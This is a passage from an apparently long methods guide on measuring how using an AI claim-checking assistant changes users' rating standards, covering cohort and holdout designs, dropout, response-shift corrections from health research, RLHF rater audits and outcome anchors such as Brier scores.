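Google's method needs a daily supply of people who have hardly used the new system. A developer with fewer users can start random groups on the new version in different weeks. Let $T_k^{w}$ be the average score in week $w$ from people who started in week $k$. The effect of $t$ weeks' exposure is then

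$$\hat\delta_k(t)=T_k^{k+t}-T_{k+t}^{k+t}$$

In week 2, for example, the developer can estimate the effect of two weeks' use by comparing people who started in week 0 with people who are just starting. In week 3, the developer can estimate the same effect again by comparing people who started in week 1 with that week's newcomers. *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing* (Simionato, Tonon and colleagues, 2026) combines all such estimates, giving more weight to the more precise ones. If one estimate is 3 points with a standard error of 1, and another is 6 points with a standard error of 2, the weights are 80% and 20%. The combined estimate is 3.6 points with a standard error of about 0.9.

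Simionato and colleagues tested the method by adding artificial effects to 14 days of click data from 41,768 users. Its confidence intervals were half as wide as those from Google's daily comparison. The method works only if people who start later resemble those who started earlier. Assigning start dates at random ensures this, but letting people choose when to sign up doesn't, because early adopters often differ from everyone else.

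### Cheaper designs and their assumptions

A developer who can't fill all four cells can still learn something from part of the table.

| Design | Result in the example | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh raters score the current version in March and in September | the gain by newcomers' standards | newcomers' own standards have not changed |
| Some users keep the old version and rate it in both months (a fixed-tool arm) | no drift, if they still give it 70 | the new version would have changed users in the same way |
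| A random group misses every update for a year or more (a long-term holdout) | 70 for the old version and 75 for the new, on the same date | the group stays comparable and doesn't learn about the updates |
| People stop using either version for some weeks before scoring (a washout period) | the 4-point gain, if the old standards return | the effects of use disappear during the break |
| Groups with different histories score the same version at the end | −6 on the old version or +1 on the new | history affects scores for the other version equally |

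The fixed-tool arm could badly mislead this developer. Its users still give the old version 70, so the developer would conclude that users hadn't changed and credit the whole 5 points to the tool. But the arm includes only people who keep using the old version, and the 6-point loss occurs among people who use the new one.

Using the assistant hasn't changed fresh raters, but they may bring higher expectations from rival products. To check for this, the developer can ask the September panel to score the March version as well. If the March panel gave it 70 and the September panel gives it 67, newcomers have become 3 points harsher. If the September panel then gives the new version 73, the gain is 6 points, although comparing that 73 with the March panel's 70 would show only 3. The 6-point gain is based on newcomers' judgments, and long-standing users may judge differently.

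A long-term holdout suits a developer who releases many small updates, because it measures their combined effect. In *The consumer welfare effects of online ads*, Collis describes such a group at Facebook, which runs thousands of A/B tests a day and keeps some users out of all the changes. By itself, the holdout provides the same comparison as a long A/B test. At the end, the developer can fill the other two cells by asking some of the holdout group to score the new version and some of the remaining users to score the old one. The developer has to keep an old model running until then, and should still give the holdout group security fixes.

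### When users don't change back

A washout restores users' old standards only if the effects of use wear off. An experiment on the social network X suggests that some don't. In 2023, X let people choose between an algorithmic feed, which selects and ranks posts, and a chronological feed of posts from the accounts they followed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned active users in the United States to one feed or the other for about seven weeks. They also recorded which feed each person had used before, so the results for the 4,965 people who finished form a similar two-by-two table. One survey measure was hostility to Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

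| Feed before the experiment | Hostile after seven weeks on the chronological feed | Hostile after seven weeks on the algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological | 33.4% | 40.9% |
| Algorithmic | 40.2% | 41.0% |

Switching the algorithm on brought people to about the same level as those who already used it, while switching it off made almost no difference. Other political questions showed the same pattern. On an index of all the questions about policy and current news, switching it on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching it off had an effect of 0.02, which could easily be chance. Neither switch had a detectable effect on which party people identified with.

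Seven weeks without the algorithm thus did not work as a washout. A study that enrolled only existing users of the algorithmic feed and took it away from half of them would have found little difference, and researchers might have concluded that the feed didn't affect political views. An earlier study of Facebook and Instagram, which replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one, found no effect on attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues argue that such a result can't rule out a lasting effect from earlier exposure.

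A likely reason the effect persisted is that people whose algorithm had been switched on began following more conservative activists, whose posts would then appear in the chronological feed too. The claim-checking assistant could also have effects that outlast its removal if its users cancelled a newspaper subscription or began reading the sites it cites most often.

Users had chosen their original feed themselves, so the top and bottom rows of the X table contain different people. The 24% on the chronological feed were slightly older and more likely to have been to college. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the asymmetry, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, could contribute to it. The experiment also didn't switch the algorithm on for anyone and then off again.

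The assistant's developer can test reversal more directly by adding a group that uses the new version for a month and then returns to the old one. If the group's ratings of the old version climb from 64 back to 70, the change was temporary. If they stay at 64, a washout of that length won't restore the earlier standards.

### Dropout, spillover and short trials

Random assignment makes groups comparable at the start, but they may not stay comparable if more people leave one group than the other. Suppose everyone on the old version finishes the month and rates it 70 on average, while a fifth of those on the new version quit. The people who remain rate the new version 75 on average, but those who left would have rated it 45. The new version appears 5 points better, but its average would have been 69, 1 point below the old version's, if everyone assigned to it had stayed and rated it.

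Simionato and colleagues simulated a similar failure at a streaming service that began showing ads between streams. In the first week, the ads raised clicks by 0.32 on average. The estimated long-term effect per remaining user was only 0.02. But the ads also drove people away, and including the clicks lost with them, the total effect was −0.70. The researchers built the departures into the simulation, so it shows only that averages over remaining users can miss such a loss.

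The same calculation doesn't work for satisfaction. Someone who leaves a streaming service stops clicking on its ads, but someone who leaves the claim-checking assistant may have been satisfied with it. The developer should ask people for a rating when they quit, and report how many left each group alongside the scores. Comparing the ratings that each group's leavers gave before the experiment can show whether different kinds of people left, even when equal numbers did.

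When some ratings are still missing, Lee bounds can show how much they might affect the result. Suppose 90% of one group and 80% of the other answer the final survey. The analyst removes the highest ninth of ratings from the first group, so that the response rates match, and calculates the difference between the groups, then repeats this with the lowest ninth removed instead. Leaving aside sampling error, the true effect among people who would have answered in either group lies between the two results, provided that group assignment doesn't make some people more likely to answer and others less likely. In the X experiment, 22.7% of people who had to change feeds dropped out, compared with 20.9% of the others, and Gauthier and colleagues used Lee bounds to check that dropout didn't explain their findings.

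Groups can also affect each other. A user of the old version may see a colleague's verdicts with links and start to find their own inadequate. If this lowers old-version users' rating of their version from 70 to 67, the measured effect of using the new version shrinks from 6 points to 3. Assigning whole teams to one version reduces contact between groups. To measure the remaining spillover, the developer can give the new version to a tenth of the teams in some offices and half the teams in others, then compare old-version users' ratings between the two kinds of office.

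In a trial that is too short, users seem to hardly change. If ratings approach their new level exponentially and take four weeks to cover half the distance, a two-week test captures 29% of the eventual change and a twelve-week test 88%. A month would capture half, so the old version's 6-point loss would eventually become 12. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) describes how Microsoft checks for such changes by splitting each user's time in an experiment into two halves. On msn.com, this check found a novelty effect in the number of clicks. When the check finds a significant change, the researchers usually recommend a longer experiment. If it finds nothing, users may still change later.

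### When people won't work without AI

The no-tool group can be the hardest to recruit, because people who have come to depend on AI may refuse to join it. METR had this problem in its follow-up study of programmers, which again randomly allowed or forbade AI on each of more than 800 tasks. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had kept some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. One programmer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it.

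A study will underestimate how much time AI saves if participants withhold the tasks on which it helps most. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI would save one hour on each of the first five and eight hours on each of the other five, cutting the total time by 45%. If the programmer submits only the first five tasks, the measured saving will be 10%.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made programmers less willing to work without AI, though METR thinks their higher expectations of AI mattered more. Task times had become harder to measure, because programmers using AI agents often worked on something else while they waited. A study's records show refusals and unfinished no-AI tasks but not the tasks people withheld, so researchers need to ask about those or compare the submitted tasks with everything else the person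 did that month.

METR is considering alternatives that would each ease part of the problem. More people might comply if the experiments were shorter, more intensive and better paid. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would stop them from choosing their own, but the tasks might not resemble their normal work. Assigning each programmer to use AI for everything or for nothing would reduce the selection of tasks, but METR expects even more people to refuse to take part.

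Withholding one feature may be easier than withholding all AI. PPC Land's *Researchers find Google AI Overviews cut publisher clicks* reports an experiment in which a browser extension hid the AI summaries in Google's search results from 374 users for two weeks, while a comparison group of 396 saw the normal page. The developer of the claim-checking assistant could similarly hide its verdicts and leave ordinary search available. But most participants will have seen AI answers before, so the experiment would measure the effect of taking them away. The X results suggest that this can differ greatly from the effect of never having had them.

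The two-by-two design avoids much of this difficulty, because people who would refuse to give up the assistant may accept an older version. The developer can then measure improvement between versions, but not how much better users do with the assistant than without it.

### When no fresh raters are left

Fresh raters become scarce as a product spreads, and those who remain become less typical. If 95% of adults have tried the assistant, the other 5% may distrust AI or rarely check claims. Their low ratings would reveal little about how everyone else judged it before using it. Panel members can also gradually stop being fresh as they try rival assistants or read AI answers in search results. The developer should therefore ask them about exposure to similar tools, and compare each new panel's age, education and habits with those of earlier panels.

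The developer can recruit a large panel before release and draw a different random group from it for each session, so that nobody rates twice. Some members will still try the assistant on their own, and excluding them would skew the panel toward people who are less interested in it. Scheduling all the sessions within a few months can reduce this problem.

Even when everyone has used the assistant, nobody outside the company has used its next version. A staggered release can therefore still create groups with different amounts of exposure to that version, and comparing their ratings will show how using it changes people. The comparison can't reveal how people would have judged the assistant if they had never used any version, so the developer has to measure that before the product becomes common.

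## Correcting questionnaire answers for changed standards

A developer who can't control who uses a tool, or who starts measuring after everyone has tried it, can still try to correct the ratings. Psychologists and health researchers have worked on such corrections since the 1970s, when a training programme seemed to make its participants worse.

*Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021) recounts a 1979 report by Howard and colleagues on a programme designed to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards than before, yet interviews suggested that the programme had helped them. Howard suspected that the programme had changed how they judged themselves. People who have learned to notice when they dismiss an argument unheard may give themselves a worse score even if they now do it less often. He called this change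 in standards a response shift.

### True change and three kinds of response shift

In 1976, Golembiewski and colleagues, who studied organisations, divided changes in ratings into three kinds. *The Measurement and Control of Beta Change* (Bedeian, Armenakis and Gibson, 1980) explains them with workplace examples. In *alpha change*, the thing being rated has changed, and people still use the same scale and the same concept. In *beta change*, people use the scale differently, as when someone rates a behaviour 2 on one occasion and identical behaviour 3 on the next. In *gamma change*, people's concept of what they are rating has changed, as when a course on "peer leadership" changes what managers understand the phrase to mean.

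In 1999, Sprangers and Schwartz proposed a later version, which health researchers mostly use. They renamed beta change *recalibration* and gamma change *reconceptualization*, and added *reprioritization*, a change in how much each part of a concept matters. Vanier and colleagues illustrate recalibration with a patient who rates chronic back pain 5 out of 10, where 10 is the worst pain imaginable. After an attack of renal colic, the patient can imagine far worse pain and rates the same back pain 3.

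| Kind of change | Older name | What changes | Example from the claim-checking assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| True change | alpha | the thing people rate | verdicts become more accurate, and users rate them higher |
| Recalibration | beta | the number that a given level receives | a verdict that used to earn 80 earns 70 after users have seen a rival's |
| Reprioritization | none of its own, though some researchers include it in gamma | the weight of each criterion | the weight on sourcing falls from four-eighths to three-eighths |
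| Reconceptualization | gamma | what people take the question to be about | users come to think that a good verdict must also say what remains uncertain |

A developer can in principle convert recalibrated scores back to the original scale. The developer can also correct for reprioritization if users rate sourcing and brevity separately, by applying the same weights to both months' ratings. After reconceptualization, however, the two scores measure different things. Bedeian and colleagues call comparing them "virtually meaningless", unless the programme was meant to change the concept.

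### Asking people to re-rate the past

Howard's remedy was the *then-test*. At the end of a study, people rate their present state and then immediately re-rate their state at the beginning, as they see it now. Suppose someone rates their ability to spot false claims at 7 out of 10 before they first use the assistant. Three months later they rate it 6, and looking back, they put their earlier ability at only 4. The apparent change splits into two parts:

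$$\underbrace{6-7}_{\text{apparent change}}=\underbrace{(6-4)}_{\text{corrected change}}+\underbrace{(4-7)}_{\text{recalibration}}$$

The user seems to have lost a point but has gained two by their current standard. That standard is three points harsher, since ability that once earned a 7 now earns a 4. Sébille, Lix and colleagues (*Critical examination of current response shift methods*, 2021) subtract in the opposite order and would report the recalibration as +3 rather than −3, so anyone comparing studies has to check the sign.

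The correction works if the user applies one standard to both later ratings and remembers the earlier state accurately. In a group average, most people also have to shift in the same direction, or their shifts will cancel out.

Corrections that rely on memory can be wrong because people often reconstruct a past state instead of retrieving it. They start from how they are now and adjust for how much they believe they have changed. Psychologists call that belief an *implicit theory of change*. According to Vanier and colleagues, people who expect to have improved at something, but haven't, remember having been worse than they were.

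The user in the example may therefore not have improved at all. Perhaps their ability was always a 6, but they rated it 7 at the start and later revised that to 4 because they assumed three months of practice had helped. The ratings are still 7, 6 and 4, but the two-point gain is imaginary. People can also lower the earlier rating to justify the effort they have put in, or because they think the researcher wants to see improvement.

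An AI tool can make this problem worse by changing how users see their past selves. If the assistant sends users a monthly list of the false claims it has caught, they may conclude that they used to be gullible. Suppose they rate their present ability to judge claims 6 and would have rated their past ability 6 as well, but the list leads them to rate their past ability 4. The corrected benefit then rises from zero to two points, although their ability has not improved. A chatbot that praises users for their progress could have the same effect.

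A comparison group that doesn't use the assistant can also take the then-test, which helps correct for ordinary memory errors. Adding the group won't remove the error from the messages, because only users receive them. The false gain would still count as part of the assistant's benefit.

Some researchers have tested memory by asking people to recall the number they originally gave. Sprangers, Sawatzky and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the syntheses on definition, theory, and methods*, doubt this test, because someone with a new standard may be unable to recover an answer given under the old one. They recommend comparing the then-test with a method that doesn't depend on memory, and interviewing some participants about why their two ratings of the same period differ. Those explanations also call for some caution, because people in Wu's experiment readily justified choices they had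 never made.

Bedeian and colleagues proposed a correction that needs no memory. On both occasions, people rate how things are and how they would like them to be. The researcher then finds the line that best predicts each person's later ideal ratings from their earlier ones:

$$\text{later ideal}=a+b\times\text{earlier ideal}$$

If a user's ideals for several features of the assistant have all dropped by one point, $a$ is −1 and $b$ is 1. The same line converts an actual March rating of 4 to a 3. If the September rating is also 3, the corrected ratings show no decline.

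Months of two-line verdicts may have taught the user to want less, but the method takes the lower ideals as a sign that the user is using the rating scale differently. Bedeian and colleagues would classify a change in what the user wants as gamma change, which they say a researcher should rule out first. They treat a weak correlation between the earlier and later ideals as a warning sign. If the user wanted a little less of everything, by the same amount, the correlation would still be perfect and this check would miss the change.

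### Archived answers as fixed points

The developer can find out whether the assistant itself has improved by having users score its old verdicts again, since these still exist and nobody has to remember them. This adapts an established survey method, *anchoring vignettes*, in which everyone rates the same descriptions of invented people on the scale they use for themselves. Two patients might both call their own pain "moderate", but if one rates an invented patient's pain "moderate" and the other rates it "severe", they probably mean different things by "moderate".

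Before launch, the developer saves one weak, one middling and one strong verdict. In each survey wave, users score these three, unlabeled and mixed in with current verdicts, on a five-point scale.

| Verdict | First wave | Later wave |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (archived) | 2 | 1 |
| Middling (archived) | 3 | 2 |
| Strong (archived) | 4 | 4 |
| Live tool | 3 | 3 |

The live tool's score has not changed, but its position among the archived answers has improved. Users rated it level with the middling answer in the first wave and halfway between the middling and strong answers in the later wave. That halfway point is 3.5 on the first wave's scale, so the tool has gained half a point by users' original standards. By their later standards it has gained a full point, because they now give the middling answer only 2. Even after correcting the score, the developer therefore has to choose which standards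 to use.

These figures assume that users stretched the scale evenly between the middling and strong answers. Without that assumption, the developer can still say that the tool used to be level with the middling answer and is now above it. Adding a constant to every later score would not correct for the shift, because users became harsher towards the two poorer answers but not towards the strong one.

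The method depends on *response consistency*, which means that people judge the fixed cases by the same standard as their own cases. Users may judge archived verdicts by a different standard because they have a stake only in the claims they check themselves. They may also accept a thin answer in live use because they can ask a follow-up question.

The correction also depends on *vignette equivalence*, meaning that everyone understands the fixed case in the same way. For archived verdicts, this has to hold across time as well as across people. Suppose the middling verdict says that a rumour is unconfirmed, and newspapers confirm it in June. By September the verdict looks out of date and its score falls, so the live tool appears to have improved relative to it. The developer can reduce this risk by choosing claims whose answers won't change and by showing old and new verdicts in the same layout.

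Topp, Heesen and colleagues (2020) found both conditions difficult to meet in a study of patients, reported in *Challenges and lessons learned from using anchoring vignettes*. They recruited 100 people with multiple sclerosis or psoriasis whose doctors expected their health to change. Each patient rated 16 vignettes, and 93 rated them again three to six months later. Each patient's two ratings of a vignette should have agreed if standards had stayed the same, and the average ratings should have moved if patients' standards had shifted in the same direction.

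Neither happened consistently. The averages for 13 of the 16 vignettes did not change significantly, but individual patients often gave very different ratings the second time. Agreement between the two ratings ranged from 0.11 to 0.55 across the vignettes, where 1 is perfect. The researchers also had patients think aloud as they rated, and compared the explanations that 20 of them gave on the two occasions, but couldn't agree on what would count as a changed way of judging. A patient might mention one detail of the vignette the first time and a different one the second, which may or may not reflect a new priority.

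Topp and colleagues also found that the two conditions conflict. Adding detail to a vignette leaves less room for different readings but makes the invented patient less like the person rating it. In early tests, people who had never had the problem described were less likely to put themselves in the patient's place and use the scale as they would for themselves. Archived verdicts may partly avoid this conflict, because users read the same kind of text whether it is old or new and don't have to imagine being someone else.

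This instability is a serious problem for correcting one person's score, but less so for correcting an average. The patients' ratings of a vignette changed with a standard deviation of roughly 16 to 28 points on a 100-point scale. If the standard deviation were 20 points, the average change among 400 users would have a standard error of one point, so a developer with that many raters could detect a common shift of a few points. But the average would show no shift if half the users became harsher and half became more lenient by the same amount.

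Researchers disagree about what vignettes can be used for. Sébille and colleagues list them as a way to detect reprioritization but not as a way to adjust people's scores. Topp and colleagues cite one longitudinal study that found them useful for identifying response shift and another that judged them unsuitable for correcting self-ratings. Rescaling an AI tool's score against archived answers would therefore go beyond what health researchers have established.

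### Testing whether the questions still work the same way

A developer who asks several questions can also look for changed standards in the pattern of answers. Suppose users rate the assistant's verdicts on sourcing, accuracy, clarity and completeness. A standard statistical model treats all four answers as signs of one underlying opinion of quality. The average answer to question $j$ at time $t$ is

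$$\text{average answer}_{jt}=\tau_{jt}+\lambda_{jt}\,\kappa_t$$

where $\kappa_t$ is the average underlying opinion. The *loading* $\lambda_{jt}$ is the number of points by which the answer rises when the underlying opinion rises by one. The *intercept* $\tau_{jt}$ is the answer expected when the underlying opinion is zero.

*Longitudinal measurement invariance* means that each question keeps the same loading and intercept over time, so a change in the average answers must come from a change in opinion. To test it, researchers fit one model that holds the loadings and intercepts constant and another that lets them vary. If the first fits clearly worse, they look for which questions' loadings or intercepts changed.

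| What changes between the two times | Usual interpretation |
|---|---|
| A question's intercept | uniform recalibration: people answer higher or lower by the same amount whatever their opinion |
| The size of a loading | reprioritization: the question counts for more or less in the overall opinion |
| Which loadings are zero | reconceptualization: a question starts or stops belonging to the concept |
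| The variation that the underlying opinion doesn't explain | non-uniform recalibration: people stretch or shrink parts of the scale |

Suppose all four questions average 6 in March. In September, accuracy, clarity and completeness average 7, but sourcing averages 5. If every loading is 1, the usual reading is that the underlying opinion rose by one point and the intercept for sourcing fell by two. Users seem to like the verdicts more but judge the sourcing more harshly.

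The sourcing may have become worse. Sébille and colleagues describe a similar case in which patients' ratings of their most acute pain fall while their general pain hardly changes. The patients may have adapted to pain, or they may have taken a painkiller that works only on acute pain. This ambiguity will be common with AI tools, because developers often change one feature at a time. An update that breaks half the source links could produce the same statistical pattern as users becoming stricter about links.

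A third explanation fits the September averages just as well. The underlying opinion may have fallen by one point, while users became two points more generous about accuracy, clarity and completeness. Researchers normally prefer the explanation in which fewer questions have shifted, and Sébille and colleagues say the method assumes that only a minority of questions have shifted.

When most questions shift together, the method can give the wrong answer. Suppose a rival's release makes users harsher about everything, and all four averages fall from 6 to 5. No question stands out from the others, so the test finds no response shift and the model reports that users' opinion of the assistant has dropped. In general, lowering every intercept by $\lambda_j c$ has the same effect on the averages as lowering the underlying opinion by $c$:

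$$(\tau_j-\lambda_j c)+\lambda_j\kappa=\tau_j+\lambda_j(\kappa-c)$$

Even with unlimited data, average ratings alone can't separate a change in the assistant from a change in users' standards. Adding more questions of the same kind won't help if the change in standards affects them too. Users may also become more lenient about everything, which would make an unchanged assistant look better.

Carlier, van Eeden and colleagues (2019), in *Testing for response shift in treatment evaluation of change in self-reported psychopathology*, used this method with 206 psychiatric outpatients in the Netherlands. The patients answered 37 questions about their symptoms twice, an average of 19 weeks apart. Their total score fell from 66.7 to 57.3, which suggests they were improving. The researchers found signs of reconceptualization in questions about mood and of reprioritization in questions about physical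 and cognitive problems, but no recalibration.

Those findings depend on a model that described the answers poorly. On one common measure of fit, where values above 0.95 are acceptable, it scored 0.87 at the first assessment and 0.92 at the second. Another measure was outside the acceptable range both times and got worse. Sébille and colleagues warn that a wrong model can produce false signs of response shift or hide real ones. A developer who asks only one question, such as overall satisfaction from 0 to 100, can't run this kind of test because it examines the pattern among answers to several questions.

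### How common and how large response shift is

In *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures*, Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues (2023) reviewed 150 studies, nearly all of people with a medical condition. Out of 4,868 possible response shifts, researchers detected 793, or 16%. A much larger share of the studies, 130 or 87%, reported at least one shift, but most studies tested many questions or areas of life and so had many chances to find one.

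The rate depended heavily on the method. Studies that used the then-test found recalibration 39% of the times they tested for it, compared with 16% for studies that used the kind of model described above, with loadings and intercepts. Memory errors may explain some of the difference, and so may the models' inability to detect shifts that most questions share. The two groups of studies also covered different patients and questionnaires.

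Sawatzky and colleagues found a median recalibration of 0.22 standard deviations for both methods, in the cases where they could calculate its size. If the assistant's ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, that equals 4.4 points, nearly all of its rise from 70 to 75. Changes in priorities or concepts were smaller, with medians rarely above 0.15.

The figure of 0.22 probably overestimates the typical shift. The reviewers recorded the size of each effect but not its direction, so chance differences could not average out to zero. A study of 50 people with no response shift would still typically show an effect of about 0.1. The effects calculated from the models also came almost entirely from cases where researchers had already detected a shift.

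Small averages can also hide large changes in individuals. Half of the then-test results lay between 0.10 and 0.38, and a few were much larger. In some studies, patients named the areas of life that mattered most to them and weighted each one. By the researchers' criteria, 68% of these patients changed their priorities or their idea of quality of life. Some of that change may be forgetfulness, because a patient who forgets an area they named last time appears to have redefined quality of life.

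These numbers come from patients, and illness and treatment can change someone's outlook far more than software usually does, though someone may use an AI assistant many times a day for years. The medical results are therefore a reason to check for response shift in ratings of AI tools, but we can't use them to predict its size.

### What counts as a response shift

Researchers still disagree about how to define response shift. Sprangers and Schwartz defined it in 1999 as a change in what a person's self-evaluation means. Vanier and colleagues define it as an effect that occurs whenever change in the thing measured does not fully explain the change in scores. If a user's idea of a good verdict changes but their scores still track the assistant's quality exactly, only the first definition counts this as response shift.

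Taken literally, the second definition would also include someone who raises their score to please the developer. In 2023, Sprangers and colleagues excluded such cases by requiring that a change in meaning cause the mismatch. Earlier definitions covered only people's evaluations of themselves. The 2023 definition also covers judgments of other people and of objects, such as works of art, so it is easier to apply to ratings of an AI tool.

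The revised definition is hard to apply with numbers alone because, according to Sprangers and colleagues, no existing quantitative method can attribute its results unequivocally to a change in meaning. They recommend interviews as additional evidence, but interviews have limits too. In *Response shifting*, Schick-Makaroff, Davey and colleagues (2026) reviewed 14 studies that asked patients about their experiences through interviews or similar methods. All 14 reported evidence of response shift, but the researchers in ten also noted other possible explanations, such as faulty memory or difficulty putting feelings into words.

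Interviews can reveal how people understand a question. In one study, more than half of the stem cell transplant patients had changed what they regarded as a good quality of life. Some called theirs good for their age, or good considering what they had been through. In another study, men treated for prostate cancer tended to leave sexual and urinary problems out of their health ratings because they didn't regard these problems as part of their health. Similarly, a user might rate an assistant's "quality" highly while knowing that its sources are poor, and a follow-up question could reveal this.

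It is also unclear when a response shift needs correcting. Carlier and colleagues leave open whether the shifts in their patients were measurement bias or an intended effect of the treatment. A patient who learns that poor sleep can be part of depression may answer differently because the treatment has worked. A user's harsher rating may likewise reflect learning, so the developer should publish the uncorrected score next to the corrected one.

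### Auditing the people who rate AI

None of these studies tested the then-test, anchoring vignettes or measurement invariance on ratings of an AI tool, so a developer who uses them is borrowing methods that remain disputed even in medicine. Work on AI raters is at an earlier stage. For example, *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes a way to audit the judgments used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which paid raters compare pairs of answers and a model learns to produce the kind they prefer.

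The proposal concerns raters changed by stress rather than by familiarity with a tool. Raters who spend weeks reading about abuse or suicide might come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort. If these raters make a share $f$ of all comparisons, and stress changes their probability of choosing the comforting answer by $\delta$, that answer's overall win rate changes by $f\delta$. With $f = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.15$, an answer that would have won 50% of comparisons wins 53%.

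Collecting more comparisons under the same conditions won't remove the three points, because the affected raters are all biased in the same direction. Shared working conditions can also make the data less informative than the same number of independent judgments. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk imagine 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between the judgments of people in the same group. Those raters would provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the correlation directly.

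An auditor looks for signs of such a change in records of who chose what, and when. Choices might drift during a long session or after a run of distressing material. Raters who work under the same conditions might change at the same time. The auditor would first account for changes in topic, instructions and model version, since any of these could also alter people's choices. If the drift then disappeared, the evidence that stress affected the choices would be weaker.

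Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have not yet reported any results. They make five predictions and propose a pilot study comparing three versions of one openly available model on 200 prompts. The pilot would test whether their measures of emotional style in the models' answers are reliable, not whether stressed raters caused that style. Most of the evidence that raters' work is stressful comes from content moderation, and it is uncertain how far that evidence applies to people who compare answers.

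The developer of the claim-checking assistant could adapt the audit by recording exposure instead of stress. With each rating, the developer would log how long and how often the person had used the assistant, and which version. If 60% of ratings came from long-standing users, and those users had become 10 percentage points more likely to prefer a two-line verdict, the overall preference for short verdicts would rise by six points. Following the same people over time would keep differences between heavy and light users from distorting the comparison, but it wouldn't separate the assistant's effect from that of rival products or the news.

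Randomly assigning exposure is the stronger check, and it would also let the developer test the corrections. In the earlier example, using the new version for a month lowered people's ratings of the old version by six points. If scores for archived answers of similar quality also fell by about six points among those users but stayed level in the other group, the developer would have some reason to trust archived answers as a correction in later surveys that have no randomised group.

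## Checking scores against outcomes the tool cannot change

Archived answers and re-rated memories still depend on users' judgment. An *outcome anchor* checks the score against something the tool can't change. For example, if users of the claim-checking assistant say they feel better informed, the developer can test whether they now judge more claims correctly.

### Four kinds of anchor

| Anchor | What it measures | Delay and cost | How it can be contaminated |
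|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with an answer key | whether users' beliefs are correct | results the same day, but experts have to write and check the key | the writers use AI, or drop questions the tool gets wrong |
| Forecasts that later resolve | whether users' probabilities match events | weeks to years; scoring is cheap, but it takes many questions | users pick easier questions, copy a market price, or change the event by acting on the forecast |
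| Delayed results of a decision | whether acting on the tool's advice helped | weeks to decades, with a comparison group to follow as well | people drop out, or report the result themselves |
| Tests taken without the tool | what users can do alone | days to months, and people have to come back | users consult an AI anyway, or recognise the questions |

An answer key is independent of the assistant only if its writers didn't rely on the assistant or a similar model. Suppose the assistant judges 80 of 100 claims correctly, and the key's writers, using the same underlying model, copied ten of its 20 mistakes. A user who accepts every verdict then scores 90 instead of 80, and a user who rightly rejects those ten verdicts loses points.

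The choice of questions can also favour the tool. Before their four-week study, Rani and colleagues ran their system on 55 news items and removed the six that it misclassified. Participants' 21-point gain with the chatbot was therefore measured only on items the chatbot had already classified correctly, and would probably be smaller on ordinary news.

Forecasts can be scored against actual events, so nobody needs to write an answer key. But users may choose what to forecast, and *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment* (Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues, 2017) points out that the usual scoring rules ignore that choice. If users move from hard questions to easy ones, their accuracy rises even though their judgment hasn't improved. Giving everyone the same questions prevents this, as long as whoever writes them doesn't make them easier over time.

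Users can also score well by copying the market price. *The copier line*, an analysis of 423,396 resolved forecasts on market questions, puts the score for doing so at 70.93, on an index where coin-flip odds earn 50 and perfect foresight earns 100. The median score in a group of superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, was only 4.67 points higher. A developer whose users can see a market price should therefore measure how far their forecasts beat it. Using a crowd's forecast in place of the outcome until events resolve is also risky, because crowds are accurate partly because their members err independently. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes AI as a single source that many forecasters consult privately, so their errors may no longer be independent.

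Forecasts can also be self-fulfilling. A commenter in the forum discussion *Superforecasters learning to choose easier questions* cites accusations in early twentieth-century newspapers that partisans were manipulating betting odds to create a bandwagon effect. The developer can avoid most of this problem by asking about events that its users are too few or too far away to influence.

Questions that have already resolved would remove the wait, but the AI may have seen the answers. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of claims that AI matches superforecasters, argues that this makes results on such questions hard to trust and recommends live tournaments.

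The results of decisions come closest to what people want from advice, but they are hard to collect. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 2,302 people in the United Kingdom. Of those who discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75% later reported following its advice. But the paper reports no significant long-term effect on well-being compared with casual conversation. The researchers asked about well-being right after the conversation and again two weeks later, according to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*. A developer who counted only how many people took the advice would have recorded a success. Well-being is self-reported, though, so it is only partly independent of users' judgments. Whether someone got the job they applied for would be a better check.

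When results take decades, researchers can simulate them. MIT Sloan describes a study that collected 1,000 adults' own requests to AI models for financial advice, then simulated people following such advice from age 22 to 89. Simulation gives immediate results, but they are no more reliable than the researchers' model of incomes, investments and taxes.

Testing people without the tool shows whether a benefit lasts after they stop using it, and can reveal a loss of unaided skill. The test needs new questions because people tend to find a claim more believable when they have seen it before. Churina and colleagues therefore gave people both repeated and new claims after ten days.

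### The Brier score

An answer key shows how often users are right. To find out whether they are also as sure as they should be, the developer can ask for a probability with each answer and calculate a *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

$$\text{Brier score}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability a user gives to answer $i$ being correct, and $o_i$ is 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. Lower scores are better. A user who is 90% sure and right scores $(0.9-1)^2=0.01$, and one who is 90% sure and wrong scores 0.81. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Brier introduced the score for weather forecasting in 1950, according to *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). The same paper reports scores of 0.096 for superforecasters and 0.121 for the general public on one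 set of forecasting questions, but scores on different sets aren't comparable, since some questions are harder than others.

Suppose the assistant's users answer yes-or-no questions about claims in March and again in September. Over that time, their satisfaction rises from 70 to 75, and they become more confident and more accurate.

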